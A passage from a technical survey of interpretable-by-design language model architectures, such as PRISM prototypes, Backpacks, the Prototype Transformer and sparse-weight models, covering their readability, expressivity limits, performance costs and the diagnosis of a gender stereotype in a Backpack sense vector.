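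Models broke down in training when fuzzy units made up more than half of each layer. Oskin later let each unit learn how much to act like an ordinary neuron. With an added penalty against dead units, no unit stayed fully ordinary, and 87 percent of the computation Oskin counts as important went through clearly on-or-off units.

One addition produced more recognisable units. A fuzzy unit sees only the current position, so Oskin added units with a short memory:

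E_t = max(M_t, γ × E_{t−1})

M_t is how strongly a feature is present at token t, and γ is learned and sets how quickly the unit forgets. γ is typically about 0.63, so a unit that responds fully to "more" in "more expensive" still has a value of 0.63 at "expensive", where it can help predict "than". Oskin found such units for comparatives followed by "than" and passive verbs followed by "by". They make up a few percent of the network and are mostly in late layers. The results come from one training run per design.

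### Attention values between 0 and 1

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but the vector the head moves is usually unreadable. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, applied a sigmoid to each entry of that vector, so that the entry indicates how strongly some feature is present. Oskin left the matrix that writes the result to the residual stream unrestricted. An earlier attempt had forced each head to write in terms of vocabulary words, and the heads learned to output the same thing regardless of the text.

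Across five variants, 44 to 62 percent of the entries became clear detectors that respond to some contexts and not others, but this measure does not show what the entries detect. Oskin traced how a combined model with fuzzy feed-forward layers produced "worst" after "it was the best of times, it was the". A main contribution came from a superlative detector combined with a negation detector.

The example is less impressive than it looks because an ordinary model also wrote "worst", and standard post-hoc tools found a superlative unit and a unit for negative words behind that prediction. The new design adds readable attention. The line also opens a famous Dickens novel, so both models may have memorised it. Oskin notes that the experiments cover one model size with one training run each, and that attention in the early layers of the combined model stopped responding to the text.

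### What the weights alone can tell

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) has since applied a stricter standard, mostly to ordinary transformers. A component's name must fit both the tokens that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and tests of the model's behaviour must confirm it. By this standard, weights alone narrow the tokens a unit might promote only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, which would be some 7,000 tokens out of 50,000. Narrowing them further requires running the model on text to see when the unit is active.

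Weights are more informative about what activates a unit once a researcher has averaged the model's internal states over sample texts. In an ordinary model, they then identified 59 percent of a unit's eight strongest inputs but did worse than chance on lower-ranked inputs. This is partly because the usual activation function, GeLU, can give a smaller output for a larger input. For example, it turns −3 into almost 0 but −0.75 into −0.17. When Oskin replaced GeLU with a function that always rises, such as the sigmoid, the weights were equally informative about inputs of all ranks.

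A bad model can also score high on such tests. Three of Oskin's eight training runs of the ordinary model failed. The worst had a perplexity of 39.5, twice that of the successful runs, yet its units' inputs were easier to read from the weights than those of any successful run. Its early layers represented less variety, so there was less to read.

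## Predictions built from stored examples

A model's readable parts can also be examples. An explanation by example identifies the stored text that produced an output, or prototypes, which are learned vectors that represent groups of similar texts. The reader can compare the passages directly instead of interpreting a formula. Rudin's image classifier worked this way when it compared a bird's head with heads in training pictures. For a language model, it is difficult to establish that an example actually produced the output.

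### Computation, influence and resemblance

Suppose a model answers "French" to the Darrieux prompt and displays the sentence "Darrieux, a native speaker of French, was born in Bordeaux." This sentence could relate to the answer in three ways.

- Computation: the model keeps the sentence in a store and reads it while answering. Deleting it from the store changes the probability of "French" immediately, without any retraining.
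- Influence: the sentence was in the training text and changed the weights in a way that made "French" more likely. The direct test is to train the model again without the sentence. Researchers would have to do this several times, because two training runs on the same text also produce somewhat different models.
- Resemblance: the sentence is similar to the prompt and answer. A similarity score is enough to show this, and a sentence can score high even if it was written after the model was trained.

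Training text can also influence an output without resembling it. A model might have learned to answer "French" from thousands of sentences about other people with French-sounding names. Madsen and colleagues describe how Steerling-8B retrieves training text similar to an output, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the text influenced the output.

### Looking up the next word

An n-gram model predicts by computation from stored text. It searches a large collection of text, the corpus, for the last few words of the prompt and counts which words came next:

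P(y) = (number of matches followed by y) / (number of matches)

Older n-gram models match a fixed number of words. Infini-gram, a system from 2024, matches the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus.

*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) added a second search, through the prompt. The idea comes from induction heads, attention heads in ordinary transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The small Transformer Program that completed "a1b2b2a" with 1 had learned to do the same.

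Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The native language of Danielle Darrieux is French" and ends with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The two searches might find the following:

| Source | Longest exact match | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | "Danielle Darrieux is" | "a" 14 times, "the" 4 times, "remembered" twice |
| Prompt | "language of Danielle Darrieux is" | "French" once |

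The corpus alone would give "a" a probability of 14/20 and "French" a probability of zero. The longest match in the corpus contains the name but not the words "mother language", so the counts come from sentences about something else. The match in the prompt is longer, so the model uses it and predicts "French". The earlier sentence in the prompt caused this prediction, because without it the model would fall back on the corpus and predict "a".

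When there is no long exact match, as is often the case, the model uses fuzzy matching in the prompt. A neural network scores how similar each earlier passage is to the current one, and these scores replace whole counts. If the passage before "French" scores 0.6, the passage before "English" scores 0.2, and all others score zero, "French" gets a probability of 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent.

Kim and colleagues report that their model predicted the next word correctly up to 26 percentage points more often than earlier interpretable models such as Infini-gram. A revised version of the paper, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), gives a gain of up to 25 points.

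Fuzzy matching makes the explanation less complete. A reader can still see which passages contributed and by how much, but not why the network computed a similarity of 0.6 for one of them. A Backpack has the same weakness, since an opaque transformer sets the weights of its readable senses.

The hand-built search is also simpler than what transformers learn. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention scores of trained induction heads with a rule that looked for an exact match of the latest token. The rule recovered about 65 percent of the performance that the model lost when he switched the heads off. Letting it match the last two tokens as well recovered another 10 percent. Approximate matching may account for some of the remainder. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*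 (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match contexts approximately, which has much the same effect as smoothing, the classical way to stop n-gram models from giving zero probability to anything they haven't counted.

### PRISM's mixture of prototypes

A lookup model has to keep its corpus. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard and Guide Labs, describes PRISM, a transformer design trained instead to summarise its training text in thousands of prototypes. The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion weights and 16,384 prototypes.

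PRISM changes only the last step of an ordinary transformer. Each prototype p_i is a learned vector of the same length as the final hidden vector h. The model measures the cosine similarity between h and every prototype, replaces negative values with zero and keeps only the largest, 32 of them in the biggest model. These similarities are the activations a_i. The residual r is whatever the active prototypes fail to reproduce:

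r = h − (sum over active i of a_i p_i)

ℓ_y = r·W_y + (sum over active i of a_i × (p_i·W_y))

This sum has the same form as Steerling's, with prototypes in place of concepts. The activations can't be negative, so a text can resemble a prototype but can't count as its opposite. A prototype can still lower a token's logit, because p_i·W_y can be negative.

Ley and colleagues illustrate the design with a version trained on children's stories. In one prompt, a boy learns that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", and the model predicts "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" as likely next words. Sixteen prototypes are active. One represents set phrases and mainly supports "bit", as in "a little bit". Another represents practical actions and supports "help". A third supports "love", "care" and "effort". For the third, the researchers retrieved training passages about care, effort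 and creativity.

### Pulling prototypes towards text

Nothing described so far makes a prototype resemble any training text. Without further pressure, the p_i would be arbitrary directions that happen to be useful for rebuilding h, like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Ley and colleagues therefore add two clustering losses to the usual text-prediction loss and a penalty on the residual:

R₁ loss = −(average over prototypes of the highest activation on any token in the batch)

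R₂ loss = −(average over tokens of the highest activation of any prototype)

The R₁ loss pulls each prototype towards the hidden vector of its nearest token, and the R₂ loss pulls each token's hidden vector towards its nearest prototype. Because the whole transformer trains at the same time as the prototypes, the model can lower these losses by moving the prototypes towards the hidden vectors or by rearranging the hidden vectors around the prototypes, and it probably does both. In PRISM, the similarity of two tokens' late-layer hidden vectors predicted fairly well whether the tokens would share prototypes, and much better than it did in an ordinary transformer.

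In the children's-story models, which have 124 million weights, clustering raised the average prototype's similarity to its nearest token from 0.18 to 0.99, while the text-prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. In one example, the model had to continue "she made a big, yummy" with "cake". The prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in the unclustered model, and "cake", "pastry" and "dessert" in the clustered one. Ley and colleagues picked this example by hand, but an average over many predictions shows a difference in the same direction.

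They also tested how much the predictions depend on the prototypes. Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, which almost doubles perplexity. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.1, which makes the model nearly useless. The predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, at least in this small model. But the unclustered model gave almost the same result, with increases of 0.61 and 7.9, so the test can't show that the prototypes stand for examples.

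Ley and colleagues treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster, not as a literal stored example. They leave out the step in which image classifiers like Rudin's replace each prototype with the nearest piece of a training picture, because one context in a text can have many reasonable continuations.

Many of the clusters have little to do with a text's subject. In *PRISM*, an earlier post about the 1.6-billion-weight model, Ley and Adebayo (2025) estimated that about 35 percent of the prototypes concern word forms and about 20 percent grammar. One prototype, which a language model labelled "psychological concepts", is active after phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and makes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely. Another completes place names that begin with "San". The training passages behind such a prototype show how a phrase usually continues, but they aren't sources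 for a claim.

### From prototypes back to training text

Ley and Adebayo introduced PRISM to identify which training samples a model relies on when it predicts a token. Their method finds in advance the training tokens nearest to each prototype. For a new prediction, it lists the neighbours of the active prototypes and weights them by activation. This takes no more computation than generating the token.

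The method measures resemblance, and its weights don't depend on which token the model predicts. Suppose two prototypes have activations of 0.8 and 0.4 and contribute 0.4 and 2.0 to the logit for "bit". The first prototype's neighbours get twice the weight of the second's, although the second prototype contributes five times as much to the logit. Multiplying each activation by p_i·W_y would fix this, but the neighbours would still be passages that resemble the prototype. Ley and Adebayo found that scanning about 1 percent of the training text was enough to find neighbours about as close as any. The passages shown may therefore be a few of many equally good matches, with no special role in the answer.

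The 2026 paper also estimates how much a training passage influences an answer. Its score measures how training on the passage would move the prototypes and how that movement would change the answer's probability. This is a version of influence functions, a post-hoc technique that normally covers far more of a model's weights. Restricting it to the prototypes saves a lot of computation. A version that stores a short record for every training token was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established influence method.

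Ley and colleagues checked the scores in two ways, using five queries on a children's-story model with 124 million weights. The fast version kept roughly 80 percent of the training sequences that the full prototype score had ranked in its top 5 percent, but this compares the method only with itself. The rankings also overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC, which is better evidence. However, EK-FAC is also an approximation, and the researchers say they don't treat it as ground truth. Earlier studies they cite found that influence estimates for deep networks can disagree with the results of actual retraining.

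Nobody has yet retrained the model without the passages that PRISM ranks highest, and Ley and colleagues leave this to future work. The score holds the rest of the transformer fixed, while retraining could change which prototypes become active. In the largest model, the prototypes add only 1.7 percent to the number of weights, so a passage that taught the model something through the other weights might receive a low score. There is therefore good evidence that PRISM's links to training text show resemblance, but only weak evidence that they show influence. The model never reads the retrieved passages when it answers, so it does not compute its predictions from them.

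### Prototypes as channels

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, ICML, 2026) uses the word "prototype" in a different sense. Its prototypes are learned vectors, each defining a channel through which tokens pass information to later tokens. No loss ties them to any training passage. These channels replace attention in every layer, whereas PRISM leaves attention unchanged.

Each layer has 32 prototypes. When the model reads token j, it compares the token's vector x_j with every prototype P_k, and a softmax over the prototypes divides the token among the channels. Apart from a scaling factor, the share that goes to channel k is

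w_jk = softmax over k of (x_j·P_k)

Each channel keeps a running average of what it has received. At position i, it contains

c_k = (sum over j < i of β_k^(i−j) w_jk V(x_j)) / (sum over j < i of β_k^(i−j) w_jk)

where V is a learned matrix and β_k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the channel forgets. To read the channels, the model compares the current token with the prototypes again, through another learned matrix, and adds up the channels' contents using the resulting weights.

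The half-life of a channel, −ln 2 / ln β_k, is the number of tokens after which a contribution has lost half its weight. It is about 6.6 tokens when β = 0.9 and one token when β = 0.5. Suppose a channel received a share of 0.8 from a token ten positions back, 0.1 from the latest token, and nothing else. The older token would make up 76 percent of the average with β = 0.9, but less than 2 percent with β = 0.5. In the trained model, channels with short half-lives tended to respond to local things such as punctuation and very common words.

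Yordanov and colleagues argue that this design encourages each channel to specialise, because unrelated contents in the same channel get averaged. It probably doesn't force channels to specialise completely, since the average of two vectors that point in different directions still contains something of both.

To check whether the prototypes capture nameable concepts, the researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 the ten passages that activated each prototype most, along with the most active tokens in each passage. GPT-5.1 named the main theme, rated from 1 to 10 how clearly that theme was separated from others and how many passages contained it, and counted the unrelated themes. The researchers did the same for an ordinary transformer of similar size.

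| Units | Separation of main theme | Passages with main theme | Unrelated themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, better of two selections | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Null baseline | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The prototypes are clearly easier to interpret than the attention heads they replace, but only slightly easier than sparse autoencoder features. Their ten strongest passages still contain an average of almost four unrelated themes, which is far from one meaning per unit. The SoLU experiments also showed that a unit's strongest passages are the ones most likely to make it look as if it has a single meaning.

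Changing the prototypes gives more direct evidence. One prototype in a late layer seemed to stand for "female". When Yordanov and colleagues disrupted it, the probability of "women" fell by 3.1 percent on average and by as much as 16.6 percent in one test sentence. Disrupting a "male" prototype raised the probability of "women" by up to 17 percent, while disrupting a gender-neutral one had almost no effect. The "female" label therefore describes an effect the prototype has on predictions as well as the texts that activate it. Other labels have less support. For the word "mental", the average fall was only 0.7 percent. The researchers warn that some prototypes remain polysemantic and that the labels are approximations.

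## What interpretable designs cost in expressivity and performance

Making a model readable usually means restricting it, and a restriction can have four kinds of cost:

- Expressivity: the design may be unable to compute some functions from text to predictions, whatever weights training finds.
- Loss: the model may predict worse than an opaque baseline of the same size trained on the same text.
- Parameters or compute: the model may match the baseline's loss only with more weights, more training text or more calculation.
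- Hardware efficiency: the model may need few calculations, but of a kind that chips or standard software perform slowly.

The Prototype Transformer, which replaces attention with 32 channels, shows why operation counts and hardware efficiency should be reported separately. Yordanov and colleagues found that it used fewer arithmetic operations than an ordinary transformer but trained at less than half the speed, 25.2 steps per second against 55.1. Standard software is highly optimized for ordinary attention, and a new design doesn't benefit from that optimization.

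Reporting the increase in loss as a percentage can also make a drop in performance look too small. An increase from 2.42 to 2.62 is only 8 percent, but it raises perplexity by 22 percent.

### Superposition and slack

Superposition is the main reason to expect interpretable models to be less expressive or larger. If a transformer whose vectors have 1,000 numbers stores 10,000 features, a design that gives each feature its own number must drop 9,000 of them or widen the vectors to 10,000 numbers. Widening turns a square weight matrix with 1 million entries into one with 100 million. Leo Gao and colleagues similarly describe the hypothesis that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections. If that is right, the readable version of a model is the larger network, which needs more memory and compute.

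The counterargument is that training determines a model's loss much more tightly than its internal structure, so a constraint does not hurt performance if it only selects a readable structure from many equally good ones. In toy experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, networks with monosemantic neurons reached the same loss as networks with polysemantic ones. Ley and colleagues argue that language models can also reach similar losses through very different structures. In their models trained on children's stories, pulling the prototypes almost exactly onto training tokens raised the loss by only 0.007.

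Both arguments can apply to the same model, because it may have slack in one place and none in another. Kerce and Fox measured this in the Dual-Stream Transformer. Stopping attention heads from mixing their contents raised the loss by 3.3 percent, and imposing the same separation on the feed-forward layers as well brought the total increase to 7.9 percent. The feed-forward layers seem to have had less slack than attention.

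### What a Backpack cannot compute

A Backpack's weights α_sij are never negative and, for each sense number s, sum to one over the words so far. The model can therefore only average the sense-s vectors of those words, and its output is the sum of these averages, one per sense. To see what this rules out, compare the logits of two possible next tokens, y and z:

ℓ_y − ℓ_z = sum over s and j of α_sij × (W_y − W_z)·C_s(x_j)

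≤ sum over s of (largest value over j of (W_y − W_z)·C_s(x_j))

If every sense of every word in the text gives z at least as high a score as y, the last line is zero or less. The model then can't score y above z, however powerful the transformer that sets the weights.

This happens in the "river bank" example. The four sense vectors score "holiday" at −2, 2, −2 and 1, and "loan" at 0, 2, −2 and 2. "Holiday" never scores higher than "loan", so no choice of weights can make it the most likely next word. Its probability can't exceed about 35 percent, even if "river bank holiday" were a common phrase. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this limit, because it can compute a new vector for the phrase.

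Training can avoid the problem by changing the senses, for example by giving "bank" a sense that makes "holiday" more likely. But "bank" has only 16 senses, and they are the same in every text, so the restriction mostly limits how many separate associations a word can have.

A text that repeats one token is a stricter case. If every x_j is the same token x, the weights for each sense still add up to one, and the output is

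o_i = sum over s of C_s(x)

If a text consists of one repeated token, a Backpack must make the same prediction at every position. For example, its prediction is the same after "ha", "ha ha" and "ha ha ha", while an ordinary transformer could learn that the third "ha" usually ends the laugh. Any other token in the text, including a beginning-of-text marker, loosens this restriction because the model can shift weight to that token's senses.

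Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers. They point out that if at least d of the sense vectors are linearly independent, a sufficiently complex network could use them as a basis for building any output. But a basis reaches every vector only if the weights can be negative. In two dimensions, sums of non-negative multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach only the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Adding (−1, −1) makes every direction reachable, but because the weights must sum to one, the output's distance from the origin is still limited.

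A long text has thousands of sense vectors, which probably point in enough directions for most purposes. Short texts have fewer, so they are more likely to run into the restriction. The negative weights that Skianis and colleagues introduced remove part of it.

### Limits in other designs

PRISM and Steerling-8B can compute every function that their transformers could compute without the prototypes or concepts, because the residual restores whatever these leave out of the final vector. Any drop in performance must come from training, where extra loss terms pull the final vectors towards the prototypes or concepts.

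The Prototype Transformer has limited memory. In the smaller version that Yordanov and colleagues tested, each layer has 32 channels that each hold an average of 128 numbers, or 4,096 in total, however long the text is. Ordinary attention keeps a key and a value for every token. With vectors of 256 numbers, that comes to about a million numbers per layer at 2,048 tokens. When the researchers doubled the training context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the ordinary transformer's perplexity improved from 62.7 to 61.9, but the Prototype Transformer's worsened from 80.7 to 83.0. At 2,048 tokens, doubling the length of the Prototype Transformer's vectors lowered its perplexity to 70.2, while doubling the number of prototypes lowered it only to 76.1.

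The limits on how Monet's router can combine experts are milder.

### The measured costs

The table collects comparisons with opaque baselines. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks. FineWeb and Nemotron are collections of training text.

| Design | Opaque baseline | Result for the design, then the baseline | Measured by |
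|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 170 million weights | Transformer, 124 million | Perplexity 20.1 and 20.2; BLiMP 76.3 and 81.9 | Hewitt and colleagues |
| SoLU | Ordinary transformers | Alone, equal to a model 30–50% smaller; loss recovered with extra normalisation | Elhage and colleagues |
| Codebooks, on the state machine task | Same model without codebooks | Valid moves 64% and 97%; 96% with 128 codes at a time | Tamkin and colleagues |
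| Bilinear layers | Ordinary feed-forward layers | About equal | Pearce and colleagues |
| Dual-Stream, one number per pair of heads, 29 million | Dual-Stream with unrestricted mixing | Loss 2.48 and 2.42 | Kerce and Fox |
| Dual-Stream, no mixing, 29 million | Dual-Stream with unrestricted mixing | Loss 2.62 and 2.42 | Kerce and Fox |
| Prototype Transformer, 12 layers | LLaMA-style transformer | Perplexity 29.5 and 25.8; GLUE 67.6 and 71.6 | Yordanov and colleagues |
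| PRISM on FineWeb, 1.6 billion | GPT-style transformer, 1.6 billion | Average benchmark accuracy 48.95% and 48.89% | Ley and colleagues |
| PRISM on Nemotron, 1.6 billion | GPT-style transformer, 1.6 billion | Perplexity 17.90 and 15.50; accuracy 47.3% and 49.7% | Ley and colleagues |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Dense models of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Leo Gao and colleagues |
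| Steerling-8B | Open models of similar size, 2 to 16 times the compute | About 10% below their average benchmark score | Madsen and colleagues |

In every row, the design's developers also did the measuring and chose the baseline. The small Steerling-like model that Barbiero and colleagues trained is a rare outside check, and its perplexity was close to the opaque baseline's.

The Backpack roughly matches the transformer's perplexity in the table only because it has 37 percent more weights. Hewitt and colleagues didn't train a transformer of the Backpack's size, 170 million weights, but extending the trend across their three baselines suggests that it would have a perplexity of roughly 18 to 19. At equal size, the Backpack's perplexity is therefore probably several percent higher than a transformer's, perhaps 10 percent.

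Smaller Backpacks compared better with transformers. A Backpack with 40 million weights had 8 percent lower perplexity than a transformer with 30 million. The advantage fell to 4 percent with 100 million weights against 70 million, and to under 1 percent in the largest pair. As size increased, the Backpack also fell further behind on BLiMP, from 2.2 points to 4.2 and then 5.6. This trend is discouraging, though three sizes are too few to establish it reliably. Hewitt and colleagues say it is uncertain whether Backpacks would remain a viable alternative at larger scales.

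The Backpack was more accurate than the transformer on LAMBADA (37.5 percent against 34.9), which tests predicting the last word of a passage from distant context. Hewitt and colleagues find the contrast with BLiMP curious and don't explain it. One possible reason is that BLiMP uses short sentences, which give a Backpack the fewest sense vectors to combine, while LAMBADA uses longer passages. Another is that the missing word in LAMBADA has often appeared earlier in the passage, and some of a word's senses make the model more likely to predict that word again.

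The Dual-Stream rows understate the increase in loss, because their baseline already has the split residual stream. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, about 3 percent. The version that Kerce and Fox recommend therefore probably has a loss about 6 percent higher than an ordinary transformer's, rather than 2.5 percent. This estimate is rough, because elsewhere in the paper nearly the same configuration has a loss of 2.84 instead of 2.48, a difference six times as large as the 2.5 percent increase.

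The Prototype Transformer does worse on perplexity and GLUE than the model it was compared with, but a language model that judged texts written by both preferred the Prototype Transformer's somewhat more often. Their ratings of 1,021 and 975 correspond to the Prototype Transformer winning about 57 percent of comparisons. Making the model and its training set larger narrowed the perplexity gap only from 15.0 to 14.3 percent.

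The two PRISM rows are the most informative because they share a design. On FineWeb, prototypes did not measurably reduce benchmark accuracy after 10 billion tokens. On Nemotron, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's perplexity and accuracy after 10 billion. The Nemotron models also had a larger vocabulary, and Ley and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the difference. The results suggest that slack depends on the training text and set-up as well as on the architecture.

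PRISM adds only 26 million weights because it gives each of its 16,384 prototypes a vector and uses the model's existing output weights to score tokens. Giving each prototype its own score for each of 50,257 tokens would add about 823 million. PRISM trained at 97.3 percent of the ordinary model's speed.

An interpretable model can match a conventional model's loss and still be worse in ways the loss doesn't measure. Oskin reports that transformers built from fuzzy-logic units perform about as well as a conventional baseline, even with a penalty that stops units from being active together. The penalty makes concepts easier to isolate but prevents the model from reusing one unit for several purposes. Oskin suggests that this may make the model worse at combining ideas in unfamiliar ways, but hasn't yet measured the effect.

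### The price of sparse weights

Leo Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. They used loss on Python code to measure capability, and the average number of connections in the circuits for their 20 small tasks to measure interpretability. They then varied the number of nonzero weights and the model's total size separately.

With the total size fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model improved this trade-off. Even with the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model could have both lower loss and smaller circuits. It has more places to put those weights, so it can compute everything the smaller model can, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

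Longer training did not bring the same improvement as greater width. It lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a sparse model doesn't necessarily become more readable as it gets better.

Widening a sparse model takes a lot of compute because ordinary hardware multiplies by all the added weights, even though most are zero. In the sparsest models, about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications by a weight contribute nothing. Skipping them is difficult because graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The slower units can pick out individual weights, so on arithmetic alone, using them should be faster when fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. But fetching scattered numbers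 from memory also takes time, and Leo Gao and colleagues found that in practice using them was faster only below about 1 percent.

Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Each training step needs three large multiplications per weight matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to compute how the weights should change. The first two use the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because its result is used to choose which absent connections to restore. If all three take equally long, skipping every zero in the first two can make training at most three times faster.

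Better software could reduce the waste, as could fixing the many neurons that stop responding during training. But Leo Gao and colleagues think part of the problem is fundamental, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a chip for dense models can use for calculation. They conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible. As a more realistic goal, they propose a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in stronger models.

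### Guide Labs' scaling fits

Madsen and colleagues are much more optimistic about scale. They report that adding the concept module reduces performance by a small amount that is fixed for each type of model, regardless of scale. They compared next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. At each level of compute, they trained models of several sizes to find the best one.

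They also fitted a formula that predicts the loss of larger models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants estimated from small models. The formula predicted Steerling-8B's validation loss to within 0.11.

That prediction is useful for planning a training run, but it isn't precise enough to show how much the concepts raise the loss. Its error of 0.11 in the loss is about 12 percent in perplexity, while the restrictions in the recommended Dual-Stream model raise the loss by only 0.06. If concepts raised the loss by that much at 8 billion weights, the prediction error could hide it. The better evidence that concepts raise the loss only slightly is the direct comparison of models with and without them, which was made at smaller scales.

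Madsen and colleagues describe the "fixed" offset as a shift in the scaling exponents, but a fixed difference between exponents doesn't produce a fixed difference in the quantities they predict. If something grows as C^0.50 with compute C in one kind of model and as C^0.52 in another, the ratio between them grows by 15 percent with every thousandfold increase in compute. Such a change would be small over the range they tested, but it might not be over a much longer range.

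A concept library of fixed size takes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, which complicates comparisons between them. The concept module makes up 4 percent of Steerling-8B's weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would fall below 1 percent in a frontier model. In a model with 50 million other weights, giving each of the library's 33,732 named concepts a vector of 512 numbers would add 17 million weights, about a quarter of the total. PRISM's 16,384 prototypes likewise add 10 percent to a model with 124 million weights but only 1.7 percent to one with 1.6 billion. Part of any improvement with scale may therefore come from the library taking up a smaller share of the model.

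Madsen and colleagues also found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with compute, for both next-token and diffusion models. Larger models detected concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed content more cleanly, relied less on the residual and had concept vectors that better matched their names. This trend doesn't show that people can understand more of what a larger model computes. Larger opaque models would probably also detect concepts more accurately if someone fitted probes to them, and less reliance on the residual could mean more use of unnamed concepts.

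The benchmark comparison also can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. Steerling-8B scored about 10 percent below the average of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. At the same size, that much compute corresponds to roughly 3 to 22 trillion training tokens, compared with Steerling's 1.35 trillion. Some of the gap surely comes from this difference, and some may come from using diffusion or from the choice of training text. The comparison does show that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable. Measuring the module's effect at this size would require training the same diffusion model on the same text without it.

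### Why the two findings are compatible

Sparse training restricts every weight matrix in the model, including those in the attention and feed-forward layers. Guide Labs adds a module after the last layer and leaves the transformer below it dense. This difference likely helps explain why sparse training needs at least 100 times the compute, while Guide Labs' module adds 4 percent to the weights.

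Leo Gao and colleagues count the connections a model needs for a task, while Madsen and colleagues measure how well the final vector divides into concepts. Both groups found that larger models do better on their measure, but a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Steerling-8B could score perfectly on all four of Guide Labs' measures and still have circuits as large as an ordinary transformer's, and a sparse model could have tiny circuits but no named concepts.

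Designs in the table generally lose more performance when they restrict more of the computation or give the model no way around the restriction. Steerling-8B and PRISM mainly constrain the last step and keep a residual. The pure bottleneck that Barbiero and colleagues tested also constrains the last step but has no residual, and it predicted text far worse. The Prototype Transformer changes attention in every layer and has clearly worse perplexity. Bilinear layers are an exception, since they replace every feed-forward layer with little or no loss in performance. They allow a different set of functions instead of removing most of the connections.

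## Finding the cause of an error

The drawbacks of an interpretable design are easier to accept if its readable parts help people find out why the model makes mistakes. Diagnosing an error means identifying a component that, if changed, would have prevented it.

Suppose a model answers "English" to the Darrieux prompt. "The model gets the native languages of French film stars wrong" describes the error but does not identify a component. A researcher might then find a unit that is more active before wrong answers than before right ones. This unit is a correlate: it might respond to rare names, which the model often gets wrong, without making "English" any more likely, and switching it off would then not change the answer. A diagnosis would be that a "Hollywood" variable raised the logit for "English", and that the model answers "French" without it.

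Some changes prevent an error without revealing its cause. Subtracting 10 from the logit for "English" could stop the model from wrongly answering "English", but it would also spoil correct uses of the word. A good diagnosis should hold for similar errors in texts the researcher hasn't examined, and a change based on it should leave most correct answers unchanged. Some errors have several causes, so changing one only makes the error less likely. Others aren't caused by any particular component, for example when the model never learned the fact.

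### A gender stereotype in one sense vector

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the source of a gender stereotype in a Backpack. After "The CEO believes that", a language model tends to give "he" a higher probability than "she", and replacing "CEO" with "nurse" reverses the order. The bias seems to come from the profession word, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

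Inspecting the sense vectors revealed the part responsible, sense 10. In many stereotypically gendered profession nouns, this sense raises or lowers the scores of pronouns in line with the stereotype. The table lists some of the tokens it affects most.

| Word | Raised by sense 10 | Lowered by sense 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | "professional" (+12.2), "She" (+11.6) | "himself" (−13.4), "His" (−13.2), "he" (−11.4) |
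| "developer" | None among the examples | "She" (−15.3), "herself" (−15.1), "her" (−13.0) |

For "developer", the stereotype appears only among the tokens that the sense makes less likely. Someone who read the sense in the usual way, by listing only its highest-scoring tokens, could have missed it.

Sense 10 of "nurse" scores "She" 23 points higher than "he". The direction of this effect is the same in every context because the sense's vector never changes and its weight can't be negative. The rest of the sentence can change only the size of the effect. With a weight of 0.1, the sense adds 2.3 to the difference between the two words' logits, which makes the odds of "She" against "he" ten times as high. With a weight of 0.01, it raises the odds by only about a quarter.

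Hewitt and colleagues tested the diagnosis on 40 professions in 13 short prompts, such as "My nurse said that". For each prompt, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack averaged 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the profession word lowered the average to 2.88, which eliminated about 44 percent of the excess over 1. The rest must come from other senses, other words or the transformer that sets the weights. They don't report the effect of removing a different sense, so part of the drop could come simply from weakening the profession word.

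They also tried a similar change on an ordinary transformer, using the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removing it from the embedding of the profession word. The ratio fell only from 7.02 to 6.72. This suggests that the bias is harder to locate in the transformer, but the test covers only the embedding, where the computation starts. A search of the later layers might have found a better place to make the change.

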